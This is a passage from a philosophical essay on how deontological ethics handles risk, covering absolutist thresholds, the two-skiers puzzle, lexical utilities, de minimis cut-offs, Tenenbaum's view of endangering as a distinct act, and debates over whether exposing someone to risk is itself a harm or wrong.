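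Courts face the same dilemma. Judges can never be certain that a defendant is guilty, so if they needed certainty, they could punish nobody. If they may punish on weaker evidence, a large court system will almost certainly punish some innocent people, and those who run it know this. Anscombe could reply that no judge knowingly punishes an innocent person, because he never knows which defendants are innocent. But then her rule would not forbid him to punish a man he thought 99 per cent likely to be innocent.

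Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, and allow harm that we foresee but do not intend if the good is great enough. They can forbid every risk of breaking their rule without forbidding driving, because drivers do not intend to run people over. Huemer doubts that we can be certain of our own intentions. His more serious objection is that we sometimes intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether he is innocent, as a judge does when sentencing a defendant. The judge could say that he doesn't intend to punish the man *as an innocent person*. But this kind of absolutism is supposed to condemn a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy, and the pilot could say the same about its inhabitants, since his plan would work just as well if they were all soldiers.

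### Two Skiers

An absolutist could compromise by adopting a threshold, similar to the one in the High Risk Thesis about rights, and forbid any act with, say, more than a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against such thresholds with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot him dead. You may kill a skier who is trying to kill people, but not one who is unaware of the danger. Each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

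Shooting either skier is below the threshold. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.116

or 11.6 per cent, which is above it. So you may shoot the skier on the left, and you may shoot the skier on the right, but you may not shoot both.

The absolutist could judge each shot separately, which would allow both. But suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would have an 11.6 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold would rule it out. It is hard to believe that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

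Huemer thinks that thresholds conflict with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". According to this principle, if you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and you may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The principle doesn't apply when doing one thing makes it wrong to do the other. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, you may cut either wire but not both.

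An absolutist could say that the skiers are like the wires, and that shooting one makes it wrong to shoot the other because your total risk would be too high. Huemer replies that this would soon shut down the courts. Suppose they convict only defendants whose chance of being innocent is one in 10,000. If the limit on total risk is 10 per cent, the courts would have to stop after 1,054 convictions, when the chance that at least one person was innocent passes that limit. If each juror counts only the trials she has sat on, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. With a 5 per cent limit, a new juror would need 95 per cent certainty to convict, while one who has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent would need about 99 per cent.

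Many absolutists, including Anscombe, would reject Jackson and Smith's case because they think you may kill someone who innocently endangers others. Huemer therefore prefers the example of criminal trials, where almost everyone accepts that the innocent have a claim not to be punished.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends judging each choice separately. Deontologists think you should not tell one lie now to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, so they already refuse to add up wrongs across different choices. If you kill both skiers with one bullet but could have shot them separately, Tarsney thinks you make two choices, one about each skier, and carry them out with one movement. If you can only kill both or neither, you make one choice, and the threshold forbids killing them. So you may kill both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have used two, which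 Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

He has a better answer to the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you want to go to a match instead. An absolutist about promises would rank the possible results from best to worst as keeping a promise, going to the match when you had promised nothing, painting when you had promised nothing, and breaking a promise. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised, painting gives you an even chance of the best or third-best result, while going to the match gives you an even chance of the second-best or worst. Painting is therefore at least as likely to achieve any given rank or better, and sometimes more likely, but this is no longer true if the chance that you promised is below 50 per cent.

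The argument requires only a ranking of the results, so an absolutist can accept it without multiplying anything by a probability. Its weakness is that it sets the same threshold for killing as for breaking a promise. It would permit a judge to sentence a defendant who was 49 per cent likely to be innocent, unless some stricter principle also applied. Tarsney allows for stricter principles, but they would need their own justification.

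A fixed threshold also fails when every option is above it. If you must choose between an 11 per cent risk of killing someone and a 90 per cent risk, the threshold forbids both and gives you no reason to prefer the smaller one. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that this problem affects any absolutist rule that judges an act without comparing it to the alternatives.

### Counting the risk to each person

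In reply to Jackson and Smith, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) proposed applying the threshold to each person who might be wronged. Each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being an innocent victim, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. This answer is attractive if the prohibition is meant to protect individuals, because neither skier has a complaint about the risk to the other.

One of Huemer's two objections is that the skiers' problem returns when two acts endanger the same person's rights, though he accepts that such cases are less common. Two independent 6 per cent risks to one person again combine to make a risk of 11.6 per cent.

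His other objection is that the proposal prefers large numbers of victims to one. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent non-combatants, and otherwise they are all soldiers.
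- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent non-combatants.

With a threshold of 10 per cent for each person, only shooting the brother is forbidden. If the soldier had to choose between shooting the brother and using the missile, he would have to use the missile, which is certain to kill a million innocent people. Almost everyone would accept the ranking given by the expected number of innocent deaths, which is 0.101 for the brother, 50 for the building and a million for the city.

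A defender of the proposal could rule out the missile by adding a limit on the total chance of killing any innocent person, but a limit on the total caused the problem with the skiers. Choosing the missile over the brother is also the same mistake as preferring to poison the river rather than the pond, on a much larger scale.

### Ranking killing above everything else

An absolutist can avoid thresholds by comparing the options and giving killing special weight. Assigning it infinite disutility doesn't work, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025), a doctor must choose between three drugs for a patient who will die without treatment. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 per cent with one drug, 1 per cent with another and one in ten million with the third. If the patient's death is infinitely bad, all three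 drugs count as equally bad, although the doctor should obviously choose the third.

Lexical utilities solve this problem by giving each outcome two numbers and ranking outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. Suppose an innocent person's death is (−1, 0) and a mild headache is (0, −1). A million headaches are then (0, −1,000,000), which is still better than one death. The doctor's drugs have first numbers of −0.2, −0.01 and minus one ten-millionth, so the third drug is best.

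This calculation still multiplies by probability, so a 20 per cent risk of death counts as twenty times as bad as a 1 per cent risk. It violates only the continuity axiom, which requires some chance of death to be exactly as bad as a certain headache.

The drawback is that any extra risk of killing is decisive. If your friend has a headache and driving to the pharmacy carries a one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone, you may not go, however many people's headaches you could cure. An absolutist who ranks killing above failing to save people could not shoot either skier, even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that he was innocent and the avalanche would otherwise kill a million people. The second number would rarely matter, because two real options hardly ever have exactly the same probability of killing someone. A charity choosing between two delivery routes would have to take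 the one with fewer expected road deaths, even if the food then arrived too late to feed anybody.

### Ignoring very small chances

Lee-Stronach suggests combining lexical utilities with a rule that very small risks can be ignored. Regulators already use similar cut-offs. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) reports that the US environmental agency does not require the clean-up of a disused waste site if it adds less than one in a million to a heavily exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer. Adler argues that perfectly rational regulators would find such cut-offs hard to justify, though the cut-offs might save real regulators time. Smith thinks that ignoring small risks could matter even to someone with unlimited time. If the smallest chance of a death makes headaches irrelevant, someone who calculated perfectly would never have a reason to cure one.

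With a cut-off of one in 5 million, you could ignore the chance of a fatal accident and drive to the pharmacy. But the verdict then depends on how you group the possible outcomes, as it did for Boris and Doris, the commanders testing missiles. In Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, drilling into a wall has a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing asbestos. If the cut-off is one in 15,000, that chance is too high to ignore, so drilling is wrong. But if you consider blue and brown asbestos separately, the chance of releasing each is one in 20,000, so you can ignore both and drilling is permissible.

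One could group only outcomes that are equally bad, adding their probabilities together. Suppose you can cure your friend's headache with a pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If each poisoned pill would kill one person, we group the ten together, and the risk is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if one would kill one person, another two, another three and so on up to ten, the outcomes are not equally bad, so we count each separately, at one in 10 million, and ignore them all. Under this rule, you may give your friend a pill in the second case but not in the first, although the expected number of deaths is five and a half times as high in the second.

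Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible is even worse. Each of the 10 million pills, including the painkillers, is then a separate outcome with a probability below the cut-off, so every outcome is ignored. Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring only outcomes that are far less probable than the most probable one. This always leaves at least one outcome in the calculation, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

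Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable, using the sense of "abnormal" with which he distinguishes roulette from making toast. His framework gives every outcome a probability and a degree of abnormality. It removes the very abnormal outcomes, weights the rest by their updated probabilities, and ranks the options by their lexical utilities.

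This approach is much less sensitive to grouping, because abnormality doesn't divide the way probability does. "X or Y" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if we split an outcome into parts, at least one part is as normal as the whole, and splitting a normal risk never lets us ignore every part of it. Drawing a poisoned pill is as normal as drawing any other, so you may not ignore that risk even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. But a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy would need a special explanation, so you may ignore that risk. Splitting an outcome further can still change a verdict, but Smith proves that there is always a point after which it makes no difference.

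Smith can also answer a common argument for continuity. Many people say they would refuse to risk death in a gamble for $10, however small the chance, yet they would cross a quiet street to pick up a $10 note. Defenders of expected utility take this to show that these people do accept such gambles. On Smith's view the two choices differ, because being run over while crossing would be abnormal and losing the gamble would not.

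Smith admits that a probable outcome can also be abnormal. The company with the defective toasters is almost certain to kill somebody, but if each death is abnormal enough, Smith's framework would permit it to ignore the risk. He replies that the cut-off for ignoring a risk can be stricter when more is at stake, and that the framework permits people to ignore abnormal risks but doesn't require them to. He still finds the problem troubling.

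An absolutist about killing would have another problem with the framework. Suppose the only way to save a million people is to give one person a pill from a pile of a billion, one of which is poisoned. The risk of killing that person is normal, so it stays in the calculation. If killing ranks above failing to save lives, this one-in-a-billion risk outweighs the million deaths. Smith doesn't have to accept this conclusion, since he models such rankings without defending any of them. But ignoring abnormal risks makes absolutism less demanding for only some very small risks.

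Philosophers are still debating abnormality as a measure of risk. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections from Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson. His *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026) argues that reinterpreting his theory can partly avoid the objection that risks add up.

### Capping the value of saving lives

The remaining repair keeps ordinary utilities but caps the value of saving lives. Lazar and Lee-Stronach proposed a version in 2019. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the value of saving lives approaches 100 as the number of lives increases, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. Saving lives, however many, then can't justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a 5 per cent risk of killing counts as −50, which saving enough people can outweigh, and the same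 is true of any risk below 10 per cent. This seems close to what many absolutists would say about real cases.

The drawback is that each additional life counts for less. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 80 and saving twenty is worth 89. Shooting one skier counts against you by 0.06 × 1,000 = 60, so it is worth doing. Shooting the other counts against you by another 60 but adds only 9, so you must let the second ten people die. You could have saved them if their avalanche had been the only one. It is an improvement that the number of bullets no longer matters, but it is hard to see why these ten people should count for so much less because you have just saved ten others.

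A cap on the value of outcomes also requires extreme caution when people can already do a lot of good. If saving a million people is worth more than 99 per cent of the cap, it implies that you should save them for certain rather than take a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone on Earth.

Lee-Stronach defends the cap by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If you torture a child to make a whole society happy, their happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture. This is plausible for an absolutist, but it explains only why good that comes from a wrong should count for less. If a skier turns out to be guilty, you have done no wrong by shooting him, so the lives you saved should count in full. But if they count in full whenever he is guilty, saving enough people could justify a 99 per cent risk of killing an innocent man. To keep the limit of 10 per cent,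 the absolutist must cap the value of saving lives even when nobody does wrong, which Lee-Stronach's argument doesn't support.

### An absolutist form of proportion

Huemer's own solution is to drop absolutism. He gives the reason against killing a finite weight, multiplies that weight by the probability of killing, and allows enough good to outweigh the result. The table compares this rule with the others. The entries for Huemer's rule are based on the assumption that killing one innocent person is as bad as failing to save a hundred.

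| Rule | May you shoot one skier? | May you shoot both? | Does it multiply by probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent threshold for each act | Yes | Only with two bullets | No |
| 10 per cent threshold for each person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexical utilities | No | No | Yes |
| Lexical utilities, ignoring chances below one in 5 million | No | No | Yes, above the cut-off |
| Capped value of saving lives | Yes | No | Yes |
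| Huemer's finite weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An absolutist can therefore accept a form of the proportional view. With lexical utilities or a cap, a 6 per cent risk of killing someone counts 6 per cent as much against an act as a certain killing would. These absolutists agree with Huemer that the case against an act is proportional to the probability that it kills someone, but they disagree with him about how much good can justify a killing.

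The cap even lets absolutists measure how bad killing is. In their view, no amount of good would justify a killing that is certain, but some amount would justify a 5 per cent risk of one. If it takes 50 units of good to justify that risk, killing is twenty times as bad, or 1,000 units. But this method assumes that wrongs scale with probability, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Absolutists who reject this assumption could follow Tenenbaum and treat endangering someone as a different type of act from killing them.

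## Endangering as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks that risking killing another person is a different kind of act from killing them, governed by a different rule, rather than a fraction of a killing. The two acts are related, since endangering people is wrong because they might die, but it doesn't follow that the wrong of endangering someone is the wrong of killing them multiplied by the probability that they die.

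### What people can do intentionally

For the deontologists Tenenbaum has in mind, moral rules apply to acts, not states of affairs. The rule "Do not kill" requires each of us to refrain from killing, but it doesn't give every killing a negative value that we could discount by its probability.

These acts are intentional, and people can usually do something intentionally only if they know they can do it. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to run at a six-minute-mile pace, and the soldier has no idea whether he can. He can try, but trying is a different act, and a reasonable officer would tell him to do his best instead.

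What someone knows therefore determines which acts are open to her. Tenenbaum imagines that he has promised to do something for his wife but can't remember what. Buying yogurt is somewhat more likely than anything else to be what he promised, though still not very likely. On the multiplicative model, he has the same options as before, and each now has some probability of keeping the promise. On Tenenbaum's account, he has lost an option, because he can no longer keep the promise intentionally. He could buy yogurt in case he promised to, but the rule about promises doesn't require it. He may owe his wife an apology or a favour instead.

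Tenenbaum argues that people can't excuse themselves by choosing to stay ignorant, because the original rule often requires them to find out. If you ought to cook a vegetarian meal for a vegetarian guest, you can't escape the duty by not asking what she eats. You have to keep inquiring until you know. Learning that she has always lived in Texas isn't enough, but once she has told you, asking her friends is a waste of time. The duty lapses if you have no way to find out, and it gives way if the only way is to torture someone.

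### Three rules and a truck

When people cannot find out what they need to know, they need rules for the acts that remain open to them. Tenenbaum illustrates these with a theory that has three rules:

1. Do not kill.
2. Do not endanger anyone's life, except to secure a very significant good.
3. You may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

He makes the first rule absolute only to keep the example simple. The second might permit a high-speed car chase to stop a murderer, but not to make another driver apologise for cutting you off. The third might let you take your child to a public place despite her severe nut allergy. Probably neither of these two rules would let you hold a baby out of a top-floor window to give her fresh air.

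Tenenbaum's truck driver, who cannot see children in the fields from his cab, wants to sell his wheat in a town a few miles away. The trip takes a few days by road but very little time across the fields. Crossing would endanger the children for a modest profit, so the second rule forbids it, both on an ordinary day and in the July holidays. In September, the farm keeps children out for the harvest, so crossing imposes at most a trivial risk. If the driver is carrying food to a famine then, Tenenbaum thinks he is required to cross. None of these verdicts requires estimating a probability.

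The famine in July is the difficult case. Tenenbaum assumes that the driver must not cross even if there is a significant risk that the food will arrive too late by road. But if stopping a murderer is a very significant good, surely feeding starving people is too, so the second rule seems to permit the trip. Tenenbaum could add a stricter rule for driving blind through a field full of children. Or he could require a greater good when the danger is greater, which seems more natural but moves his view back towards a sliding scale.

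### The drunk driver again

A drunk driver doesn't know that he will kill anyone, so to apply Tenenbaum's rules we must first decide whether he endangers people or imposes a trivial risk on them. If he endangers them, he may drive only for a reason like getting a critically injured passenger to hospital, but if the risk is trivial, he may drive just to save a taxi fare.

Tenenbaum doubts that probability alone settles which acts count as endangering, so an act might count even if its chance of killing sounds trivial, somewhere between one in a million and one in 27,000. He says he is a below-average driver and a phenomenally bad shot, so someone might be more likely to die if he drove them somewhere than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering them. He can therefore hold that driving ten miles drunk endangers people and driving 130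 miles sober does not, even if both trips have the same expected harm. Driving drunk would then be a serious wrong, because only a very significant good could justify it. Many people believe this, and the proportional view cannot accommodate it.

Tenenbaum suspects that whether an act such as the drunk trip counts as endangering depends partly on how risks build up over time. A parent who always ignored risks as small as that of the open window would put her baby in great danger. But accumulated risk doesn't separate drunk driving from sober driving. On Levitt and Porter's figures, someone who drives 13,500 miles a year sober for forty years has about a 0.4 per cent chance of killing another person, the same as someone who drives ten miles home drunk twice a week over the same period.

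His other suggestion is more promising. Driving is essential to many activities, and he guesses that this affects what counts as endangering. Driving drunk is essential to almost none. But a defender of the proportional view can also say that the drunk driver has a worse reason for imposing the same risk. If a sober trip doesn't count as endangering because of the benefits of driving, then calling a trip endangering may only be a way of saying that its risk outweighs its benefits.

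### Risky acts as mixtures of outcomes

Hansson has a related objection to the usual way of evaluating risks. His *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares throwing a brick down on someone from a high building with throwing one down without first checking that nobody is below. To sharpen the comparison, suppose that the first thrower aims so badly that he has only a 1 per cent chance of killing his target, and that the second also has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone. Each act then has the same mixture of outcomes, 1 per cent death and 99 per cent a broken brick, even though the first thrower is trying to hit somebody and the second has failed to look.

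In his 2004 paper, Hansson traces the problem to the assumption that we can derive the value of any gamble from how good or bad each of its outcomes would be if it were certain. He sees no reason to think our judgements about certain outcomes are always more reliable than those about uncertain ones, since in many contexts we have more experience of uncertainty. He would adjust both sets of judgements until they fit together. He also thinks a moral analysis of risk should focus more on the verb "to risk" than on the noun "risk". In debates about nuclear power, for example, supporters emphasise how small the risks are, while opponents question the act of risking a disaster.

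The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal version of the objection: expected utility theory assigns an outcome the same value whatever the probabilities of the alternatives. Suppose one man plays Russian roulette on a sleeper and the chamber is empty, while another points a toy gun at a different sleeper and pulls the trigger. Both sleepers wake up unhurt. If being unhurt has a utility of 0, it has that utility in both cases. If we change it to −50 to account for the first man's recklessness, we also penalise the man with the toy gun.

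Lazar gives a reason why the odds could matter even after we know the outcome. When Allie, the demolition worker in his example, destroys a building that is 80 per cent likely to be occupied, she shows that she values not killing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times her profit from the job. When the chance is 1 per cent, we can infer only that she values it at no more than 100 times the profit. The first choice therefore shows much greater disregard for life, even if someone dies in both cases. The inference depends only on the profit and the odds she accepted, so it would hold even if the building had turned out to be empty.

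### Writing recklessness into the outcome

A defender of expected utility can describe the outcomes more fully, since the theory allows an outcome to include the act itself and the agent's motives. The sleeper in the roulette case is then "unhurt after a one-in-six gamble with her life", which can have a lower utility than being unhurt after someone clicks a toy gun.

Hansson replies that full descriptions of outcomes can cover motives and infringements of rights, but not the moral significance of taking a risk, because that isn't a property of any possible outcome. Yet it seems that a full description of the outcome in which the sleeper wakes up unhurt can include the fact that someone gambled with her life, since that is part of how the outcome came about.

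The reply does have a price, however. Let H be the wrong of causing the death, apart from the gamble, and let R(p) be the extra wrong of having taken a risk of size p, whether or not she dies. The expected wrong is then

p × (H + R(p)) + (1 − p) × R(p) = pH + R(p)

If R(p) is always 50, the total is the fixed wrong plus pH. If R(p) is (1 − p)H, every risk is as wrong as a killing. If R(p) may also be negative, the total can have a threshold or any other shape. The defender still multiplies utilities by probabilities, but we can't work out how the wrong of a risk depends on its probability without knowing R(p). The total is proportional to p only if R(p) is too.

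The fuller descriptions also make it harder to measure utilities. The standard method compares the same outcome at different odds, but "unhurt after a one-in-six gamble" cannot be the result of a one-in-ten gamble, or a certainty. Tenenbaum makes a similar point about values that change with each choice. A theorist could use them to match the right verdicts, but could no longer systematically multiply an act's value by different probabilities, which would make the multiplicative model pointless.

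### Whether thresholds return

The words "endanger" and "trivial" look like names for high and low probabilities of harm. Tenenbaum treats the boundary between them as vague, and also replies that even if probability determined which kind of act someone performs, probability might matter only because the kind of act matters.

He also doubts that the difference between knowing and not knowing is a difference in probability. A familiar example in epistemology supports him. Before a lottery draw, you don't know that your ticket will lose, although the odds against it winning are millions to one. But you can know yesterday's football score from a newspaper, even though misprints are more common than lottery wins.

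If endangering someone involves doing something you don't know to be safe, playing Russian roulette would be endangering at any odds, but making toast would not. A player who picks one of 100,000 revolvers doesn't know that his gun won't fire, while someone making toast can know that he won't burn his neighbour to death. Smith gets a similar result by asking whether a death would be a normal outcome.

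*Three conceptions of risk* argues that accounts of risk based on normalcy, or on how close a possibility is to actuality, are unacceptable in any theory of how to make decisions, because most decisions involve uncertainty and change. A case suggests why. If a driver learns that her brakes are twice as likely to fail as she thought, she has more reason to get them fixed, even if a failure would still be abnormal and she still knows she will get home.

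Knowledge may also depend on what is at stake. In one of Tenenbaum's cases, he charges children $20 to pet his llama, Larry. Laura's parents say that she was miserable for days after a different llama spat on her. He knows that Larry doesn't spit, and he tells them so. Then a friend tells him that Laura is allergic to llama saliva and would be in agony for the rest of her life if a llama spat on her again. He should now keep her away from Larry, although he has learned nothing new about Larry's habits. Someone who multiplies harm by probability would say that the same small probability now applies to a much greater harm. Tenenbaum suggests that he no longer knows that Larry won't spit, so letting Laura pet him would be endangering a child for profit.

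Hansson has a similar example. He checks a revolver carefully and says he knows it is empty. If someone then aims it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he may reasonably refuse and begin to talk in terms of probabilities.

This plausibly describes how people think, but it is an awkward defence for Tenenbaum. If a smaller chance of error rules out knowledge when the harm is worse, his rules behave very much like a probability threshold that falls as the stakes rise. His own definition of the multiplicative model includes absolute duties whose thresholds vary with the seriousness of the duty. He needs knowledge to differ from high probability in a morally important way, and the lottery case is some evidence that it does.

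In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) argues that methods for appraising probabilistic combinations of outcomes don't solve the ethical problem of risk, and starts instead from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. His 2004 paper proposes that this right gives way only when the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Most people gain from a system that lets everybody drive sober, but few would gain if it let everybody drive drunk. To tell whether a system works to someone's advantage, though, we have to compare the benefits she gets with the size of the risks she bears.

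### Risks that build up

A rule that you may kill only people you know to be culpable attackers avoids the puzzle of the two skiers, because a 6 per cent chance that each skier is innocent presumably means you may shoot neither. But the problem returns in a long war. A soldier may know each time he fires that his target is a culpable aggressor, and also know that he will probably make a mistake eventually.

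Tenenbaum's solution is to treat going to war as an act with its own rules, not just a collection of shots. He gives the example of a man who takes his dog to an office where one colleague is allergic to dogs, though he doesn't know which one. The dog would harm her only if they got stuck in the lift together. An occasional ride imposes a trivial risk. But if he becomes the lift operator and takes the dog up and down all day, he endangers her, although no single ride is more dangerous than before. Tenenbaum concludes that a series of acts can be impermissible even though each act in it is permissible.

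This seems right about the lift, and it might also explain why a habit of driving drunk is worse than any single trip. But in the lift, the obvious explanation for why a series of trivial risks amounts to endangering is the colleague's total chance of an allergic reaction. So although the act may be of a new kind, we have to combine the probabilities to recognise it.

### Multiplication in other words?

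Barrington's theory, Filtered Maximization, shows how much of this account multiplication can reproduce. It gives outcomes a "duty value" and rules out any act whose expected duty value is too low. Of the acts that remain, the agent performs the one with the highest expected value. Suppose that killing a child has a duty value of −1,000 and that the truck driver must rule out any act whose expected duty value is below −10. The table uses invented chances of hitting a child.

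| Trip across the fields | Chance of killing a child | Expected duty value | Filtered Maximization | Tenenbaum's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, wheat to sell | 2% | −20 | May not cross | May not cross |
| July, wheat to sell | 5% | −50 | May not cross | May not cross |
| July, food for a famine | 5% | −50 | May not cross | May not cross |
| September, food for a famine | 0.01% | −0.1 | Must cross | Must cross |

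The two theories give the same verdict in every case, and the filter handles the July famine without an extra rule. Tenenbaum could accept this, since he objects that such functions don't explain the verdicts they match. On his account, the driver must not cross in July because he would be endangering children, not because −50 is less than −10.

The farmland cases can't settle that dispute. Better evidence would come from acts that are equally dangerous but not equally wrong. Tenenbaum's comparison of driving with shooting is meant to provide this, but the passenger presumably wants the lift, while the target doesn't want to be shot at. A fairer test would compare driving past a pedestrian for fun with firing a gun in his direction for fun, at the same odds of killing him. The shooting still seems worse. As with low-risk roulette, this may be partly because we don't really believe the odds.

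### Ranking two acts of endangering

Firing a revolver at a sleeping person endangers them whether the gun holds one bullet or three, and Tenenbaum's rules forbid both acts unless a very significant good is at stake. The rules don't make firing with three bullets worse than firing with one, but Tenenbaum can add that it is worse, because he accepts that more risk never makes an act better. He also allows that it may be wrong to give a patient a life-saving pill that has bad side effects in two cases in a million when another pill has them in only one of the same million.

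This ranks the acts but doesn't measure how far apart they are, which matters when the safer option has a drawback. Suppose a police officer chasing a murderer can take a main street, with a 2 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, or a back road, with a 1 per cent chance. The murderer is more likely to escape if the officer takes the back road. The second rule permits either route, but the officer needs to know how much extra chance of an escape to accept in order to halve the danger. Even Hansson allows that regulators might reasonably choose safety equipment for cars by minimising expected damage.

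There is a similar problem at the other end of the scale. Suppose that the only way to save a million people is to fire a sealed revolver at a sleeper's head, and that any bullet fired would certainly kill her. With bullets in all six chambers, the shooter knows that he will kill her, so the first rule absolutely forbids pulling the trigger. With five bullets he doesn't know, so he would only be endangering her, and the second rule permits that for so great a good. Removing one bullet therefore makes a forbidden act permissible, while removing four more doesn't change whether it is permissible. Tenenbaum could avoid this by holding that endangering someone is graver the more likely she is to die. That is consistent with the idea that killing and endangering are different acts.

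## Whether exposure to risk is a wrong of its own

If endangering someone is a different act from killing her, we need a separate explanation of why it is wrong. The obvious explanation is that she might have died. But the sleeper in the Russian roulette case survived, felt no fear and never found out, so it is hard to say what the player did to her.

Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, divides explanations of why it is wrong to expose someone to a risk into two groups. Isolationists appeal to something bad about the exposure itself, such as a loss of freedom. Unificationists explain the wrong of risking a death by the wrong of causing one. The choice matters for the proportional view because a wrong that lies in the exposure itself might not shrink as the harm becomes less likely.

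### Risk as a harm

One isolationist answer is that the risk harmed the sleeper even though the bullet didn't. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes one makes them worse off. According to Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Finkelstein reasons that we would rather not face a chance of harm, and that thwarting a preference harms the person who has it.

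This harm would normally grow with the probability, since most people mind a one-in-six chance of death more than a one-in-a-million chance, but it need not grow in proportion. Someone might hate being exposed to any risk at all and mind the second bullet much less than the first. If preferences determine the harm, the first bullet would then add more harm than the second.

Bowen objects that frustrating a desire harms someone only if she wants the thing for its own sake. Suppose Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes, so getting what he wanted does him no good. In the same way, the sleeper wants not to be at risk because she wants not to be shot. Nobody shot her, so on Bowen's view, frustrating her desire not to be at risk did not harm her.

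Rowe argues that a risk cannot harm anyone on either of the usual readings of probability. On the subjective reading, a risk is someone's degree of belief. For example, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who doesn't know she is there, and pulls the trigger. She believes she has loaded one live round and that he has a one in six chance of dying, but the round is a blank and would not have hurt him even if it had fired. The risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it cannot set back Adam's interests.

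An objective risk exists whatever anyone believes, and Rowe asks when such a risk begins to do harm. Beth now has a lottery machine with twenty balls, which fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. Before she starts the machine, there is no risk. Once it has drawn a ball, the outcome is settled. Any harm from the risk itself must therefore occur while the balls are tumbling. Suppose, though, that a perfect predictor can tell that number 13 won't come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine, which suggests that the tumbling balls do him no harm.

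A guardian who knew only the number of balls would certainly pay to stop it. Rowe replies that if our ignorance of the result explains why the risk is harmful, then the risk is subjective after all, and Beth's state of mind cannot hurt Adam. This is a strong argument against the claim that risk is a harm, but not against the claim that imposing it is a wrong. Rowe agrees that Beth wrongs Adam, even with the blank.

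Bowen also argues against counting risk as a harm in a way that applies however one explains the harm. Two people receive the same electric shock, a harm of 100 units, but one had faced a 50 per cent chance of it and the other a 25 per cent chance. If the risks were themselves harms of 50 and 25 units, the totals would be 150 and 125, yet both people seem to have suffered equally. It would be even stranger to say that lightning harms one victim more than another because he was more likely to be struck.

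Finkelstein answers that when the harm occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so each victim has suffered 100 in total. Bowen replies that the same shock would then have made the first victim worse off by only 50 and the second by 75. He adds that his argument is consistent with saying that whoever imposed the risks *wronged* the first victim more.

### Lost options and insults

The philosopher John Oberdiek thinks risks reduce people's autonomy by narrowing their safe options. If someone lays a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of stepping there safely, even if they never go that way or hear about the trap. He thinks a person needs enough worthwhile options to plan a life of her own, so the loss matters even when she doesn't notice it.

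On this account, the wrong would probably grow in steps as the probability of harm rises. A path with a trap on it stays usable if the trap almost never springs. Once the trap usually springs, the path is closed, and making it deadlier takes away no further option. The number of other paths also matters, so the same risk might take away much of one person's autonomy and almost none of another's.

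The account fits traps better than roulette. Bowen asks which option the sleeper loses, since the next morning she can do everything she could have done anyway. The player risked ending all her choices, but risking a loss of autonomy is not the same as causing one. Playing roulette on a baby is no better, even though a baby has no autonomy to lose. Rowe's blank is also a problem for the account, because Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. On Beth's evidence the bench was dangerous, but Adam was in fact free to sit there safely.

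The philosopher Adriana Placani thinks that imposing some risks on people harms them by treating them as if they had no moral standing, which sets back their interest in dignity. She limits this claim to risks that people impose intentionally and without consent. Bowen finds it plausible that a greater risk would be a greater insult. But it is unclear why doubling the probability would make the insult exactly twice as great.

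Rowe points out that Beth insults Adam just as much with a blank as with a live round, so the insult does not depend on any objective risk. Bowen objects that Placani has the explanation backwards. For Bowen, exposing people to risk is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to do so, and the disrespect therefore cannot explain why we owe it.

### Being at someone's mercy

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, offer an explanation that applies even if the risk changes nothing in the victim's life. They draw on republican political theory, according to which people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Even a master who is very unlikely to interfere still dominates him.

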